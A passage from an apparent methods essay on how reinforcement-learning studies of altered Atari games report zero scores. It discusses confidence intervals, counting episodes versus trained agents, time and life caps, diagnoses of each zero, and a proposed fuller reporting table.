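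A published IQM of 0 with an interval of 0 to 0 doesn't show that the agent scored zero in every episode. A random sample of 30 episodes has an IQM above zero only if the agent scored in at least eight of them. If the agent scored in three of its 30 episodes, fewer than 1% of the samples would contain eight successes, and the 95% interval would still be 0 to 0. If it scored in four, about 4% of the samples would, which is enough to raise the top of the interval. A reader who sees only "0 (0 to 0)" therefore can't rule out three successes, which would put the upper bound on the agent's chance of scoring at 24%. Reporting the number of zero episodes would tell the reader how many successes there were.

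All these figures treat episodes as independent. If an agent fails in the same way every time, as some may have done in Freeway with stopped cars, it is more sensible to count agents:

| Independent results | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 9.5% chance of scoring in an episode |
| Separately trained agents | 3 | 63% of such agents can score |
| One trained agent | 1 | 95% of such agents can score |

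Whether to count episodes or trained agents depends on the claim. Episodes are a reasonable unit for claims about whether these particular agents would score if they played again. But papers usually make claims about a training method, such as "PPO fails on this variant", and those require counting trained agents. If 63% of all PPO agents could score on a variant, three agents picked at random would still all fail 5% of the time. It would take 29 agents, all failing, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of PPO agents could score.

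Most cases fall between these two. A rough formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent episodes by dividing 30 by 1 + 9r, where r is the correlation between episodes by the same agent. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 episodes are equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones, and the bound is about 42%.

Blüml and colleagues describe their three seeds both as trained agents and as evaluation seeds. The bound for a training method is 63% if the seeds are trained agents and 95% if they are evaluation seeds. For PPO, they are more likely to be trained agents, since the training settings list three seeds. Zeros from several learning methods, like the five in Bank Heist, make it more likely that the variant is hard for such agents in general, but they don't tighten the bound for any one method.

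### Distributions, shortfalls and worst cases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) popularised the IQM and resampled intervals in reinforcement learning. It showed how unreliable comparisons based on a handful of training runs are, and proposed two other measures that studies of altered games could use.

The first is a score distribution, a curve that shows the share of runs that scored above each possible score. For the agent with seven successes in 30 episodes, the curve would start at 23% just above zero and stay there until 1,000. Zeros are easy to see on such a curve if it uses raw scores. On a human-normalised scale, a raw zero in a game like River Raid would lie below 0. A curve that pools many games shows the share of failures but not which games they came from.

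The second measure is the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually human-level play. Any score above the target counts as no shortfall, so IMPALA's gain on Asterix couldn't cancel out a collapse elsewhere. For the agent that keeps its full score on 16 games and scores zero on four, the gap is 20% if the target is the original score. That is better than the IQM, which excludes the zeros. But an agent that loses 20% of its score on every game, and so has no zeros, has the same gap.

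*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), by Stephanie Chan and colleagues, proposes measures of risk that average only the worst results, such as the lowest 5% or 10%. If three of 30 episodes score 0 and the rest score 1,000, the average of the worst tenth is 0, although the IQM is 1,000. A worst-case measure like this reveals that an agent sometimes fails, but it is a poor guide to how often, because it is 0 whether three episodes fail or all 30 do.

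Chan and colleagues apply these measures separately to repeated episodes of one policy and to separate training runs. This distinction matters for zeros because ten zeros in 30 episodes could mean that one of three agents always fails, or that each agent fails about a third of the time. A researcher could discard the bad agent in the first case, but in the second every agent is unreliable. The pooled scores can be identical, so a report should list the zeros for each agent.

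### Caps and game-over rules

How often an agent scores zero also depends on when an episode ends. An agent with a 10% chance of scoring in each life would score nothing in 90% of one-life episodes but in 73% of three-life episodes. The standard JAXtari preprocessing ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life. If researchers leave this setting on during tests, they can't compare their share of zeros with one from full games.

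Time limits have a similar effect. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 20 ordinary Atari games. Each model played ten runs of 30 seconds of game time, and the game paused while the model decided what to do. If the game ended early, it restarted at once and the model kept playing until the 30 seconds were up.

They chose a fixed window because under the usual rules, where a run lasts until game over, a cautious player survives longer and so gets more time to score. Scores also varied more under the usual rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Demon Attack, the standard deviation was 52% of the mean score under the usual rules and 33% with fixed windows. On Phoenix, it was 62% and 44%. Adding an instruction to avoid being hit raised the model's average on Phoenix from 177.9 to 195.4 under the usual rules, but this 17.5-point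 difference is weak evidence that the instruction helped, because a similar set of runs had a standard error of 19.5.

A fixed window makes scores easier to compare, but a short one can create zeros. Suppose an agent scores at random moments, once every two minutes on average. It would score nothing in 78% of 30-second windows, 37% of two-minute games and almost no half-hour games. Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, so this is a small problem for their benchmark, but it would be serious in Seaquest without enemies, where even a good player has to collect six divers and surface before scoring.

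Score caps also matter, as the 50,000-point limit in Donkey Kong showed. A report should give the time limit, the score limit, the number of lives, and how many episodes ended at each limit.

Fu and colleagues also used three statistical tests to check whether each game's scores distinguished the models. The first compared the best model with random play, the second compared the top quarter of models with the bottom quarter, and the third looked for differences among all the models at once. Eighteen games passed at least two tests, and the other two passed one. The same check would be useful for variants. In Donkey Kong without barrels, PPO and random play both scored zero every time, so scores on this variant can't show whether one PPO agent is better than another.

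### A diagnosis for each zero

In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) listed a probable cause for every zero average in their main results. They paired a fast model, which picks about 15 actions a second, with a slower model that reasons about the game roughly once a second. The slow model's advice reaches the fast one either as text or as a set of learned numbers. Li and Shi trained two versions of the small component of the fast model that picks the action. The plain version was trained only on descriptions of the game, while the retrained version also had advice-like text in half of its training examples.

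This gave 14 combinations of game and version, five of which included a zero:

| Game and version | What scored zero | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner, plain | Fast model alone | It chooses to do nothing, and advice gets it moving |
| Space Invaders, plain | Both kinds of advice | The advice is unfamiliar input, and retraining helps somewhat |
| Q*bert, plain | Both kinds of advice | Same cause, and retraining raises the scores to 125 and 50 |
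| Seaquest, retrained | Both kinds of advice | Retraining did harm, so the plain version is better |
| Enduro, plain | Text advice | Text causes the failure, and retraining lifts the score slightly |

The list also includes Pong, where every version scored −21. That is the lowest possible score in Pong, so it is equivalent to a zero in Kangaroo. A zero in Boxing, however, is a tie. Reports should therefore count the episodes that end with the game's lowest possible score.

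Some of these diagnoses have better support than others. The one for Q*bert is fairly convincing, because retraining on similar text removed the zeros. Li and Shi also found that added text changed the plain version's preferred action 70% to 90% of the time in all six games they checked. Scores had collapsed in only three of those games, so the measurement shows that the text disturbs the agent but doesn't explain why only some games fall to zero.

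Their results also show that a zero can depend on how the agent picks its actions, so a report that omits this rule omits a possible cause of the zero. The retrained Seaquest agents scored 0 with either kind of advice when they always took the most probable action. When they drew actions at random according to their probabilities, they scored 42 with text and 33 with learned numbers. Switching to random draws lowered the plain Road Runner agents' scores from 475 to 25 and from 608 to 17.

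Always taking the most probable action can also make every episode identical. In Q*bert, the retrained version scored 125 in all 12 episodes with text and 50 in all 12 with learned numbers. Li and Shi explain that a significance test then compares only two fixed numbers and supports no conclusion about a wider population. They still list p < 0.001 for this pair in their results table, with a warning that the value is mechanical.

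A diagnosis is more useful when a simple count of behaviour backs it up. Fu and colleagues, for example, counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing for a whole turn in the second half of its Breakout runs. It did so in 48.8% of turns when its prompt contained the full game history, and in 0.7% when the prompt contained a short selection. A similar count would show whether a Freeway agent that scored zero was waiting beside the road.

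### What a full report would contain

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues recommend reporting the score on the original game, the score on the variant and the performance change for each variant in JAXtari. This is a good start, because the raw scores let a reader spot an average of zero. But the reader can't work out the two random baselines in the formula for the performance change, since these figures give only one equation. They also don't show how many episodes scored zero, although the JAXtari scripts already log the score, length and seed of every episode.

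They also advise separating results by type of change, such as new colours, new movement, new rewards or a simpler task. This is especially important for zeros because their causes differ so much.

The format below adds the missing items. Its entries describe the PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues tested on Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, and include one result from the 2024 study.

| Item | Entry |
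|---|---|
| Type of change | Simpler task that also removes a source of points |
| Agent and training | PPO from pixels, 200 million frames on the original |
| Test | 30 episodes, ten under each of three seeds |
| Picking of actions | Sticky actions at 0.25, random action 0.1% of the time |
| Score on the original (IQM) | 13,525 (12,275 to 14,243) |
| Score on the variant (IQM) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Performance change | −100% |
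| Episodes at zero | Not published; the interval implies at least 27 of 30 |
| Seeds with only zeros | Not published |
| Random play | 0 on the original, 0 on the variant |
| People | 460 on the original, 2,431 on the variant |
| Trained on the variant from scratch | Missing for this study; 0 in the 2024 study, after 10 million steps |
| Caps and lives | Three lives; no time or score cap among the listed settings |
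| Progress, such as highest floor reached | **Missing** |
| Likely cause | Punching no longer possible, and the other points hard to find |
| Confidence in the cause | Moderate; no count of points by source on the original |

The figure of 27 is based on the assumption that Blüml and colleagues resampled episodes individually. They could use their existing results to replace it with an exact count and also fill in the row for seeds. To find the highest floor the kangaroo reached, they would have to run the agents again and record its position. Training three new PPO agents on the variant would take about 12 to 18 hours on a GPU.

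The row for the likely cause should stay separate from the measurements. Otherwise, other researchers can easily cite a guess about why an agent failed as part of the result. Marking a measure as missing also helps, because a reader might otherwise assume that the researchers checked the agent's progress and found none.

### A shorter version for large benchmarks

A reasonable objection is that this can't be done for a large benchmark. Blüml and colleagues tested up to 12 types of agent on 32 variants, so 16 rows for each result would make a table of thousands of entries. Human tests are also expensive. Player payments alone would cost about £12,500 to £18,000 for all 224 HackAtari variants, with eight players per variant earning £7 to £10 each.

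But most results don't need the full treatment. A large benchmark could print three things for every result:

- the average score, with the number of episodes at the lowest possible score for each seed
- the random baseline on the same variant
- the performance change

The caps, the number of lives and the rule for picking actions usually apply to the whole benchmark, so researchers need to state them only once. An entry for an agent that scored zero every time could be as short as "0 (zeros: 10/10, 10/10, 10/10); random play 0; −100%". Researchers would report each overall average with the number of variants on which the agent scored zero.

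Researchers could then use the full format only for the zeros. In the 2025 comparison, only 16 of the pixel-based agents' 181 results on variants are an IQM of zero. Those 16 come from six variants, five of which already have human scores. Training three PPO agents from scratch on each of the six would take 72 to 108 GPU hours, a fraction of the study's own training time.
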